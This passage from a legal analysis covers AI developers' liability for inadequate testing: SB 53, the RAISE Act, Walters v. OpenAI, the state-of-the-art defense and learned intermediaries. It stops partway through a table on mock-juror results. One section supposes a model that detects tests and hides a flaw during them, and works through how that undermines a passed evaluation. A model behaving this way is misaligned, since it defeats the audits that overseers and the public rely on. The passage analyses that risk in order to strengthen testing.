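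SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models," meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

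None of this requires a particular test. A developer chooses its own methods and thresholds, and could apparently comply by reporting that outside evaluators had little involvement.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish frameworks and follow them (Davis Polk, 2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California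 Law*. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Most people injured by a chatbot would get little help from either law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One user's suicide is far outside that definition. The Hugging Face intrusion is closer, because the law covers cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. A court could well decide that the legislature did not write SB 53 to prevent either kind of injury.

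The plaintiff would also have to connect the violation to the harm. A developer that publishes its framework a month late has broken the law, but the delay probably hurt nobody. The duty to follow the framework is much more useful to plaintiffs. A company might promise in its framework to have outsiders red team a model for hacking ability for two weeks, then skip the test to meet a launch date. If the model then caused $2 billion of damage, the victims could argue that the company broke a statute and that it had itself judged the test necessary.

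The victims could not sue under SB 53 itself, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties. The RAISE Act gives private plaintiffs no right to sue either, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. But SB 53 preserves people's existing rights and remedies, so they could bring an ordinary negligence claim and offer the violation as evidence. A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to the state. No court appears to have decided who is right.

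Unless a legislature provides otherwise, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, van der Merwe and colleagues note. Some proposals would provide otherwise by giving developers a safe harbor, but SB 53 expressly does not relieve developers of their duties under other laws. In both states, the legislature also wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is close to Hand's reasoning and leaves courts to decide what due care involves.

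New York may eventually be more specific about testing. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If the department required particular evaluations, a plaintiff could point to one that the developer did not run.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The most direct ruling so far on whether an AI developer took reasonable care comes from a defamation case in Georgia. On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary, then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT a link, which that version could not open.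 ChatGPT told him so, but later produced a summary saying the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Riehl was on the foundation's board and a friend of Walters, and he knew that the summary was false. Walters sued anyway. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages.

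The second ground matters most for testing. A defamation defendant is negligent if it fails to act as a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience typical of the profession would, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. Walters's lawyer argued instead that "a prudent man" would not release a system that invents false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability.

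OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, said the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. OpenAI cited his report as evidence that it trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then refined them with human feedback. White also said it was nearly impossible to predict every error, and not technically feasible for a developer to check the accuracy of answers as the model writes them. Walters did not rebut any of this. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason's conclusion that OpenAI had "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT." She based this on OpenAI's "industry-leading" efforts to reduce hallucinations and its repeated warnings to users.

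Neither reason is about testing. A developer can work hard to reduce errors without measuring how often its model falsely accuses real people of crimes. If Walters had hired an expert, the expert could have asked whether OpenAI had measured that rate, what it was and how much it would have cost to reduce. Cason had to decide the case on evidence that came almost entirely from OpenAI.

An "industry-leading" company may also fall short of reasonable care under *The T.J. Hooper*, because it can lead an industry in which everyone does too little. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. It adds that arguing about industry standards is expensive, because the parties have to establish what the industry is,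 what its standards are and whether the defendant should have adopted something better.

The result in *Walters* still seems right. Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damage, and the only known reader did not believe the statement. In Hand's terms, L was close to zero, so it would be hard to name a precaution worth its cost. A case about a death would be very different, and a warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information" would do little for a suicidal teenager.

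*Walters* is one trial judge's ruling under Georgia law, so other courts don't have to follow it. Its main lesson for plaintiffs is that they need a witness who can say what a careful developer would have done, even if they can prove that a model fails and that the developer knew it sometimes would. The Raines are better prepared in this respect because they identify a particular kind of test and have OpenAI's own scores from it.

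### Whether to judge developers as professionals

The standard in *Walters* depended on what is typical in a profession. Courts judge doctors and lawyers similarly, and Choi asks whether courts should judge AI developers this way in all negligence cases.

Most people have to act as a reasonably prudent person would. Choi explains that this standard is objective, so an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a prudent AI developer knows. Following the industry's standards would not excuse them if the whole industry was behind. Professionals instead have to follow the customs of their field. A doctor who follows a recognized minority school of medicine is not negligent, even if most doctors think the treatment is wrong.

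The choice between the ordinary and professional standards could decide a lawsuit over testing. Suppose some developers test their chatbots in long simulated conversations before release, while a respectable minority use only short tests and rely on monitoring afterward. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could find the minority careless because long tests cost little and the danger was serious. A developer in the minority would probably win under the professional standard. OpenAI would also have a stronger defense of its May 2024 tests if they were compared only with what other laboratories did at the time.

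Choi thinks the professional standard is arguably the better fit. AI practices are changing quickly, and a single rule might not suit both a self-driving car and a chatbot. Decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have ended in disagreement, with little evidence that one method is safer than another. A jury choosing between testing methods might therefore be guessing. Choi denies that the professional standard would let the industry regulate itself, because experts would have to testify in open court about what developers really do. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, and Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst ones, as some organizations have done for cybersecurity.

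The professional standard might even help plaintiffs such as Allan Brooks, who may not be able to recover for his financial and reputational injuries in an ordinary negligence claim. Choi notes that the usual limits on recovering purely financial losses do not apply to professional malpractice. But Brooks would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's user is like a patient or client, which would be a considerable step.

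Courts have good reasons to prefer the ordinary standard, at least for now. Medicine has many thousands of independent practitioners, licensing boards and a long tradition of published research on which treatments work. The most capable AI models are built by a handful of competing companies, each with a financial interest in a custom of light testing. If courts deferred to that custom, the companies would in effect decide how much care they owe the public, which the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* is meant to prevent.

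Choi expects AI developers to reach some agreement because the community is small and its methods are fairly uniform. Courts would then have less need to tolerate rival schools of thought. If developers still disagree, it may only be because nobody has yet done the work to find out which tests are effective. A jury applying the ordinary standard can consider honest disagreement among experts without treating it as a complete defense.

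Courts could also demand more than ordinary care. Choi considers the "utmost care" the law expects of innkeepers and companies that carry passengers, but finds it hard to say what extra work this would require of a developer. It also isn't clear whether a duty of loyalty to users, like a trustee's, would require more testing or something else, such as collecting less data.

### The American Law Institute's draft principles

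The American Law Institute may eventually give judges some nonbinding guidance on these questions. Its Council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld, says in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the Institute is writing "principles" rather than a Restatement because there were not yet enough court decisions to restate.

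Geistfeld, of New York University, is drafting the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* with Ramakrishnan, who favors negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers. The project page lists Choi among the many people involved, along with judges, lawyers, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The employees should help the drafters understand how AI companies test their models, but their involvement also gives potential defendants a voice in describing reasonable testing.

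According to Ballard Spahr, the project covers testing, monitoring, guardrails, and the role of industry best practices. The participants met on June 26, 2026, to discuss a draft, but no text appears to have been approved yet. The ALI Adviser explains that the principles will deal only with bodily injury and property damage, so they will not cover a defamation case like *Walters*. The Institute shares its drafts only with members and project participants, and outsiders can't yet tell whether the drafters would judge a developer's testing by the customs of its field or by what a jury thinks it should have done.

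## The state-of-the-art defense

A developer that never tested for a failure may raise the state-of-the-art defense, arguing that nobody could have known of the risk, or avoided it, with the knowledge and technology of the time. Courts use "state of the art" to mean three different things, and a developer can satisfy one meaning but not another.

### Custom, feasibility and knowledge

Sometimes "state of the art" means only what the industry does. A developer meets this standard if it ran the same evaluations as its competitors, but tug owners who went without radios also met it, because most other owners did the same.

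"State of the art" can also mean what was technically feasible. This meaning matters mostly in design-defect claims, where the jury asks whether a safer design was available. New Jersey's highest court has said that the state of the art includes both common practice and "other design alternatives within practical and technological limits" when the company sold the product. A safer chatbot could therefore count as feasible even if no company had released one.

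The last meaning is what was scientifically knowable. It matters mostly in claims for failure to warn, because a company cannot warn people of a danger that nobody could know about. This standard is usually harder to meet than custom, since a whole industry can ignore a danger that scientists have described.

OpenAI's answer to the Raines, that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, could support any of these kinds of argument. It may be strong evidence that OpenAI did as much as its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence on whether anyone could have discovered the danger.

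### *Beshada* and *Feldman*

American courts have disagreed most about whether a company can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about, given the scientific knowledge at the time. A plaintiff who claims negligence has to show that the defendant knew or should have known of the danger, but strict liability was supposed to make the defendant's state of mind irrelevant.

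In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers and the survivors of workers sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn of the dangers of asbestos. The manufacturers argued that no one could have discovered the dangers when they sold it, but the court did not allow that defense. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1983), the court assumed that the companies knew of the dangers, regardless of what scientists knew at the time. The jury had to decide only whether a warning would have made the product safer without making it less useful.

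The New Jersey Supreme Court gave three reasons, which it restated in *Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc.* (2020). First, companies and their customers can share the cost of injuries, while a sick worker would bear it alone. Second, companies that must pay for undiscovered hazards have a reason to invest in safety research. Third, it would be unfair to excuse a company for not knowing about a hazard when its own "inadequate investment in safety" had left it undiscovered.

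That last reason applies especially to AI. What scientists know about a model's failures depends heavily on what a few developers choose to study, and outsiders often cannot examine a model before its release. A developer that does little research on how its chatbot affects delusional users helps create the ignorance it later relies on in court.

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin from 1960, when she was a baby, until the end of 1963, and her teeth turned gray. The court held that the manufacturer had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. A warning about an unknowable danger, it wrote, "warns one of nothing." The court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances rather than overruling it, and New Jersey still follows it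 in asbestos cases, as *Whelan* shows.

*Feldman* also put the burden of proof on the defendant. In a strict liability claim for failure to warn, the manufacturer has to prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable. The court reasoned that the manufacturer is the expert, often tests its own product, and sells it for profit. The same is true of AI developers, who also hold the test results and usage records. A developer that ran no tests therefore has little evidence to support its defense.

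The information does not have to be conclusive, either. The New Jersey Supreme Court cited a case about birth control pills in which preliminary findings by two leading researchers were enough to require a warning. It added that complaints from many doctors or consumers could be enough too.

Lederle's expert testified that only careful controlled studies could show whether Declomycin stained permanent teeth. But in November 1962 Lederle had proposed to federal regulators that all its drugs of this type carry a warning about staining. It then sold Declomycin without the warning for another year. The court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had considered only what Lederle knew in 1960, when the treatment began.

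### *Anderson* and the majority rule

Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at a California naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976 and blamed asbestos for his lung disease. In his case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers facing a strict liability claim for failure to warn could present evidence that the risk was unknowable. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the court asked. It thought the opposite rule would turn manufacturers into insurers of everyone who used their products. Buying insurance would not help manufacturers much, because insurers cannot calculate a premium for a hazard that nobody has identified.

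Under *Anderson*, a company must warn of any risk that experts knew about, or could have discovered, using the best "generally recognized" science of the time. The court described whether the risk was known or discoverable as part of what the plaintiff must prove, so plaintiffs have a harder task in California than in New Jersey.

The decision leaves plaintiffs a possible way around the defense because the court did not decide whether the same evidence was admissible in design-defect claims. Justice Broussard, who agreed with the result, wrote that the evidence might be irrelevant under the consumer expectations test. He cited a case about toxic shock syndrome from ordinary tampon use, in which the jury did not need to hear that the manufacturer had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. A family could similarly argue that no ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to encourage suicide, whatever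 researchers knew when the developer released it.

Most states now follow some version of the rule in *Feldman* and *Anderson*, as the count in *Who Knew?* showed. In 1991 the California Supreme Court called the states that rejected the rule a "small minority" and cited decisions from Louisiana, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington.

The Legal Intelligencer (2015) describes a Pennsylvania ruling that excluded evidence of what was technologically feasible, one meaning of "state of the art", because the state's strict liability law did not allow a defense based on negligence. Pennsylvania's highest court reopened such questions in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014). A developer therefore has to check which meaning of "state of the art" a state accepts, and for which kind of claim.

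### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. National legislatures have to write the new rules into their own law.

The directive's definition of a product includes software, while American courts are still debating in the chatbot cases whether software is a product. The directive covers free and paid products, but not open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, the preamble specifically treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

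A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Compensation can cover medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a user might have a claim if a chatbot caused them a diagnosed psychological illness, even without bodily injury.

Under the state-of-the-art defense in Article 11(1)(e), the developer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is the product's release or the period when it remained "within the manufacturer's control."

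That last phrase could matter a great deal for AI, because a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates. A chatbot on the developer's servers therefore stays within its control for as long as the service runs. The better reading is probably that the defect must have remained undiscoverable while the developer still had control. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it rely on the release date and ignore everything scientists learned afterward, but then the added words would have little effect, and a developer could leave a newly discovered danger in a product it could fix.

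A related rule supports this reading. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11(2) removes that defense if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety.

Member states can exclude the state-of-the-art defense. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. They may also pass new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and the exclusion must be proportionate and justified by the public interest. They must notify the Commission of a new exclusion and then wait up to six months. A government could in principle exclude the defense for companion chatbots while keeping it for accounting software. So a developer could have the defense in one member state but not in another.

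### What counts as accessible knowledge

The 1985 directive contained a similar defense, and the main decision on it is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Under the British statute, the defense depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect." The European Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions.

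The European Court of Justice agreed that the defense depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, in any industry, and not on industry practice or what the particular producer knew. But the court added that this knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. It still dismissed the Commission's case, because nothing showed that British judges would apply their statute more leniently than the directive allowed.

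The court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means. A free preprint in English is clearly accessible. An unpublished result inside a rival laboratory probably isn't, even if it is the most advanced knowledge in the world. This is a problem for AI, because developers do much of the best research on their models privately. A developer's own unpublished results would surely be accessible to that developer, so it should not be able to defend itself on the ground that it kept them secret.

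### Getting evidence from the developer

An injured European may have trouble finding out what a developer knew. Article 9 helps by requiring a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence were thousands of raw test transcripts.

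Under Article 10, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

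A developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose, so failing to test would not trigger the first presumption. But the developer would also have little evidence to rebut the other presumptions or to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Although the directive does not explicitly require testing, a developer that expects to rely on Article 11(1)(e) has a good reason to test.

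### A preprint two months before release

Suppose university researchers post a preprint in March reporting that a popular chatbot, after several hundred messages, often agreed with users who believed their medicine was poisoning them. The researchers found this by reading conversations that volunteers had donated, and they knew of no reliable way to test another model for the same failure. In May, a different company releases its own chatbot without looking for the problem. In August, a user who has had similar conversations with it for months stops taking heart medicine and dies.

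If "state of the art" means industry practice, the developer easily meets the standard. None of its competitors tested for the failure, since nobody had a reliable test. Following industry practice would help the developer in a negligence case, but a jury could still find that the whole industry should have done more.

The developer will have a harder time arguing that a safer design was not feasible, because a fix can exist before a reliable test does. The company could have had the chatbot restart the conversation after a certain number of messages, or told every user who wanted to stop a medicine to call a doctor. It could fairly reply that without a test nobody could have confirmed that either change worked, but it also had no confirmation that the version it released was safe.

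The result under the knowledge test depends on the court. Under *Beshada*, the developer would lose without any argument about the preprint, if a court extended that case beyond asbestos. Under *Feldman*, the developer would have to prove that the information was not reasonably available, which is difficult when anyone could have downloaded the preprint for free. Its best argument would be that one small study of another company's chatbot did not make the danger likely enough to require a warning. Under *Anderson*, the developer would probably win, because a single two-month-old preprint is hardly "generally recognized" knowledge.

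In the EU, the preprint would count as advanced and accessible knowledge, so the parties would dispute whether the preprint allowed anyone to discover the defect. The developer would argue that it could have learned about a flaw in a rival's chatbot but had no way to find out whether its own chatbot had the same flaw.

Courts have disagreed about a similar problem with infected blood. In *Brody v. Overlook Hospital* (1975), which *Feldman* discusses, New Jersey's highest court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for hepatitis that nobody could detect in the donated blood. In *A and Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court applied the 1985 directive and held that once people knew blood could carry hepatitis C, the lack of a test for finding the infected bags was no defense.

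If European judges follow the English decision, the developer in this example would have a weak defense. It could argue that doctors knew far more about infected blood than three researchers knew about chatbots. It could also point out that there are always some infected bags of blood, whereas nobody had yet shown that this company's model had the flaw. The family could answer that the researchers found the flaw by reading conversations, and the developer could have done the same. An unreliable method can find a flaw, even though it can't show that a model is free of one.

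### When the model changes after release

The user in this example died three months after the release. If another group had published a reliable test in June, the developer's position in May might no longer matter much, because it could have run the test and changed the chatbot in July. Under the better reading of the EU directive, the developer would lose the defense. A court following *Feldman* would also consider what the developer learned while the user was still talking to the chatbot, as the court in *Feldman* considered what Lederle learned in 1962.

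Frequent updates also make test results outdated. If a developer evaluates a model in March and retrains it in April, the March results are only indirect evidence about the April version. The change may have been too small to matter, but the developer needs some reason to think so. A short set of tests repeated for every update may therefore be more useful in court than one thorough evaluation before the first release.

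Updates can help a developer too. Under the European Union directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a safer model in September does not prove that the one in May was defective. A plaintiff whose injury developed over months may also have talked to five versions of a chatbot and need to know which had the flaw, and only the developer is likely to have kept the records that would show this.

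### What a passed evaluation proves

If a model passed an evaluation for the failure that later hurt someone, the result shows only that one method failed to find the problem in one version of the model. A developer that argues nobody could have discovered the risk would also have to rule out every other method available at the time.

According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored perfectly on single questions about self-harm but much lower in longer conversations, so testing could find a problem that the single questions missed.

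The California Supreme Court considered almost exactly this argument in *Anderson*. It imagined a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted the findings of others in the scientific community. The manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn anyone, which could defeat a negligence claim, but it would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. A passed evaluation is therefore better evidence that a developer took care than that the risk was unknowable. It may even weaken the second argument, because a company that tests for a danger has already thought of it.

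Testing can also miss rare failures because the sample is too small. Suppose testers run 10,000 simulated conversations and see no failures. They can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the public then has 100 million similar conversations, as many as 30,000 could still go wrong. The developer can fairly say that no affordable test before release could have reliably found a much rarer failure, perhaps one in 50 million. That is probably the best factual basis for the defense, but it depends on the failure being that rare.

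The statistics also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with the public. That assumption fails if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it.

In the worked example about suicidal users, passing a test that caught 60 percent of flaws lowered the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. Suppose the model hides the flaw whenever it detects signs of a test, and that this happens in nine out of ten tests. The test would then catch only 6 percent of flaws, and the chance of a flaw after a pass would still be about 9.9 percent, so the developer would have learned almost nothing. Real models are unlikely to hide flaws so consistently, but a developer relying on a passed test should have some evidence of how its own model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

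A developer could argue in its defense that nobody could have found the flaw because the model concealed it. That argument might succeed if nobody yet knew that models could recognize tests, but it is much less convincing once developers know this. The developer may still not know about the particular flaw, but it knows that its test might have missed one. It could tell users so, release the model to a small group first, or watch real conversations more closely.

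*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how AI systems may become harder to audit, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterward. If audits become less reliable, a developer has to depend more on the other two. A court applying the EU's rule about control could then ask what the developer found in its usage records after release.

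The defense is most believable when the developer can show why its test should have worked. For example, the developer might have planted the same flaw in a copy of the model and confirmed that the test caught it, including in conversations that the copy did not recognize as tests. If the released version then passed, the developer would have evidence that the flaw was hard to find. Without this check, a jury can't tell whether the model passed because it was safe or because the test was bad.

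## Learned intermediaries and the testing that deployers owe

Drug makers usually owe their warnings to the doctor who prescribes a drug, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine, and drug makers have relied on it for decades. Many AI systems also reach people through a doctor, a hospital or a company, so a developer that knows about a flaw will probably argue that it only had to warn that intermediary. Whether courts should accept this argument depends on what the intermediary can do with a warning.

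### *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*

Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug that doctors widely prescribed for arthritis, every day for about four years, starting in November 1958. It permanently damaged her retinas. A British medical journal first described this side effect in October 1959, and later articles stated with more confidence that the drug caused it. In 1960 the manufacturer, Sterling Drug, added the risk to a "product card" that its salespeople gave to doctors. It did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, too late to help Cornish.

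In *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), Sterling appealed an $80,000 judgment to the Eighth Circuit, arguing that it had no duty to warn of a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. Some courts had accepted this argument from companies that sold cosmetics and similar products over the counter, partly because a warning about an allergy is useless to shoppers who don't know they have it. The Eighth Circuit held that a prescription drug is different because the patient's doctor is a "learned intermediary." A doctor who knows the symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially if it develops slowly.

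Companies now rely on the learned intermediary doctrine mainly to limit their duties, but the court that named it treated the doctor's involvement as a reason for the manufacturer to warn about more risks.

The manufacturer also had to make a reasonable effort to get the doctor's attention. The Eighth Circuit let the jury decide whether Sterling had warned in time, noting that doctors did not regularly look at product cards and might have missed the change. Sterling complained that Cornish's doctors had failed to keep up with the medical literature. The court considered this irrelevant, because a manufacturer that carelessly failed to warn the doctors was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done." A developer that mentions a dangerous failure once, deep in a 200-page system card, could likewise face the objection that readers might have missed it.

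### When a manufacturer has to warn patients directly

The doctrine assumes that a doctor weighs a drug's dangers against the needs of a particular patient. Courts have made exceptions where that doesn't happen. In 1968, a federal appeals court required a polio vaccine manufacturer to warn patients directly, because no doctor assessed them individually at mass vaccination clinics. Massachusetts's highest court did the same for birth control pills in 1985. It reasoned that women often chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor about it only once a year. The American Law Institute's Restatement makes the exception general, requiring a direct warning if the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

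New Jersey added an exception for advertising. Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor implants in a woman's upper arm. Women who sued Wyeth alleged that it began advertising Norplant heavily on television and in magazines in 1991, and that none of the advertisements mentioned the pain and scarring that removal could cause. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1999), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that markets a prescription drug directly to consumers can be liable to them if its advertising does not warn them adequately.

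The majority found that advertising undermined nearly all of the usual reasons for the doctrine. Courts had not wanted to interfere between doctor and patient, but a company does that itself when it urges patients to ask for a product by name. Courts had also assumed that manufacturers could not easily reach patients, yet drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998. The doctrine also relied on the idea that doctors simply decide what is best, which was out of date because patients now had to give informed consent. Only the complexity of drug risks might still support the doctrine.

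The New Jersey Supreme Court gave manufacturers some protection by having courts presume that a warning was adequate if it complied with federal drug regulations, although a patient could rebut that presumption. Two justices dissented because they thought the state's legislature had already adopted the ordinary doctrine.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm writing about the defense of drug companies, found that no other court had by then adopted the advertising exception from *Perez*. The Fifth Circuit had even applied the ordinary doctrine to Norplant under Texas law. A developer that advertises a medical AI tool to patients therefore can't be sure whether a court would apply *Perez*.

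### What *Himes* changed

A patient who sues a manufacturer for not adequately warning the doctor still has to prove that a better warning would have made a difference. Manufacturers often defeat such claims by getting the doctor to testify that he or she would have prescribed the treatment anyway.

Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help. Her doctor then gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. Himes alleged that she had heard only about short-term memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not told her doctor the device could cause permanent brain damage and amnesia. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known.

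In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a patient's claim can survive even if the doctor testifies that he or she would still have recommended the treatment after a stronger warning. The patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. What the patient says in hindsight does not decide the issue, and the jury must take into account that the doctor would still have recommended the treatment.

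The court did not decide what happens if the doctor never reads the manufacturer's materials, which Somatics's lawyer said happened in this case. It also acknowledged that other states' rules may differ. Steven Boranian, writing on a blog for drug and device makers, complains that plaintiffs are already stretching the decision.

*Himes* could help a patient harmed by medical AI, but perhaps less than it first appears to. Doctors discuss the risks of brain stimulation with their patients, while few probably discuss the error rate of the software that helps them read a scan. A patient would therefore have trouble proving that the doctor would have passed on a warning about that error rate.

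### What a warning to a doctor does not excuse

The learned intermediary doctrine determines who should receive a warning. The California Supreme Court wrote in *Himes* that the doctrine does not exempt manufacturers from their general duty of care to patients. It therefore does not, by itself, defeat a claim that the product's design was defective or that the company carelessly failed to test it. California bars strict liability claims over the design of prescription drugs under a separate rule, for different reasons.

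A developer also needs test results before it can give an adequate warning. If it never measured how often its tool misses bleeding in small children's brains, it has nothing useful to tell a radiologist about that risk. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that it told the radiologist everything it knew, because a negligence claim also covers risks it should have known about.

The Restatement generally requires a company to adopt a reasonable safer design instead of warning people about a danger it could have removed. If a developer discovers that its tool misreads scans from a common type of scanner and could fix the problem cheaply, warning hospitals is probably not enough.

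### Sophisticated users and component makers

Developers may also use three related rules, which courts sometimes confuse with the learned intermediary doctrine.

Under the sophisticated user rule, a manufacturer need not warn trained people about dangers they already know or should know. California's highest court adopted it in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), after a certified air-conditioning technician inhaled toxic gas from heated refrigerant. A developer could argue that a software engineer knows that language models invent facts. But a user may know that a system sometimes fails without knowing that it fails on one scan in ten. The rule should apply only if the user knows the particular danger.

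The sophisticated intermediary rule covers a business that buys a product and passes it on. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which involved a supplier of raw asbestos, the California Supreme Court set two conditions for a supplier to meet its duty to warn under this rule. The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. It must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will encounter the product. The court stressed in *Himes* that this rule is distinct from the learned intermediary doctrine.

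The component parts rule protects a company from liability when it sells a sound part to someone who builds a defective product with it. Under the Restatement, the seller loses this protection if the part is defective, or if the seller substantially helps to integrate it and the integration makes the product defective. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model has a good argument under this rule. The argument is weaker if the developer's engineers helped the customer write instructions for the model and choose which documents it could search.

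### A diagnostic tool used by a doctor

A tool that marks possible bleeding on brain scans fits the learned intermediary doctrine best. A radiologist with years of training looks at the same scan, can find out about the patient's symptoms and history, and owes the patient a professional duty of care. The radiologist cannot tell from one scan how often the tool is wrong, so the developer has to provide that information. A useful system card would report:

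- how often a scan that the tool flags turns out to be normal, and how often a scan that it clears contains a bleed
- how these rates vary with the patient's age, the kind of bleed and the type of scanner
- which hospitals supplied the test scans, and how common bleeds were among their patients
- how well radiologists performed when they used the tool, compared with their performance without it
- which version of the tool the developer tested.

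Comparing radiologists with and without the tool matters because even a very accurate tool can cause mistakes if radiologists trust it too much. Developers may omit this test because a trial with working radiologists costs much more than running the software on stored images.

Error rates can also decide who wins a lawsuit. In a 2025 experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. The researchers varied what the participants learned about an AI tool. Some also learned its false omission rate (the share of cleared scans that contain an abnormality) or its false discovery rate (the share of flagged scans that are normal). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's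 at fault?* gives the percentages that sided with the plaintiff:

| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
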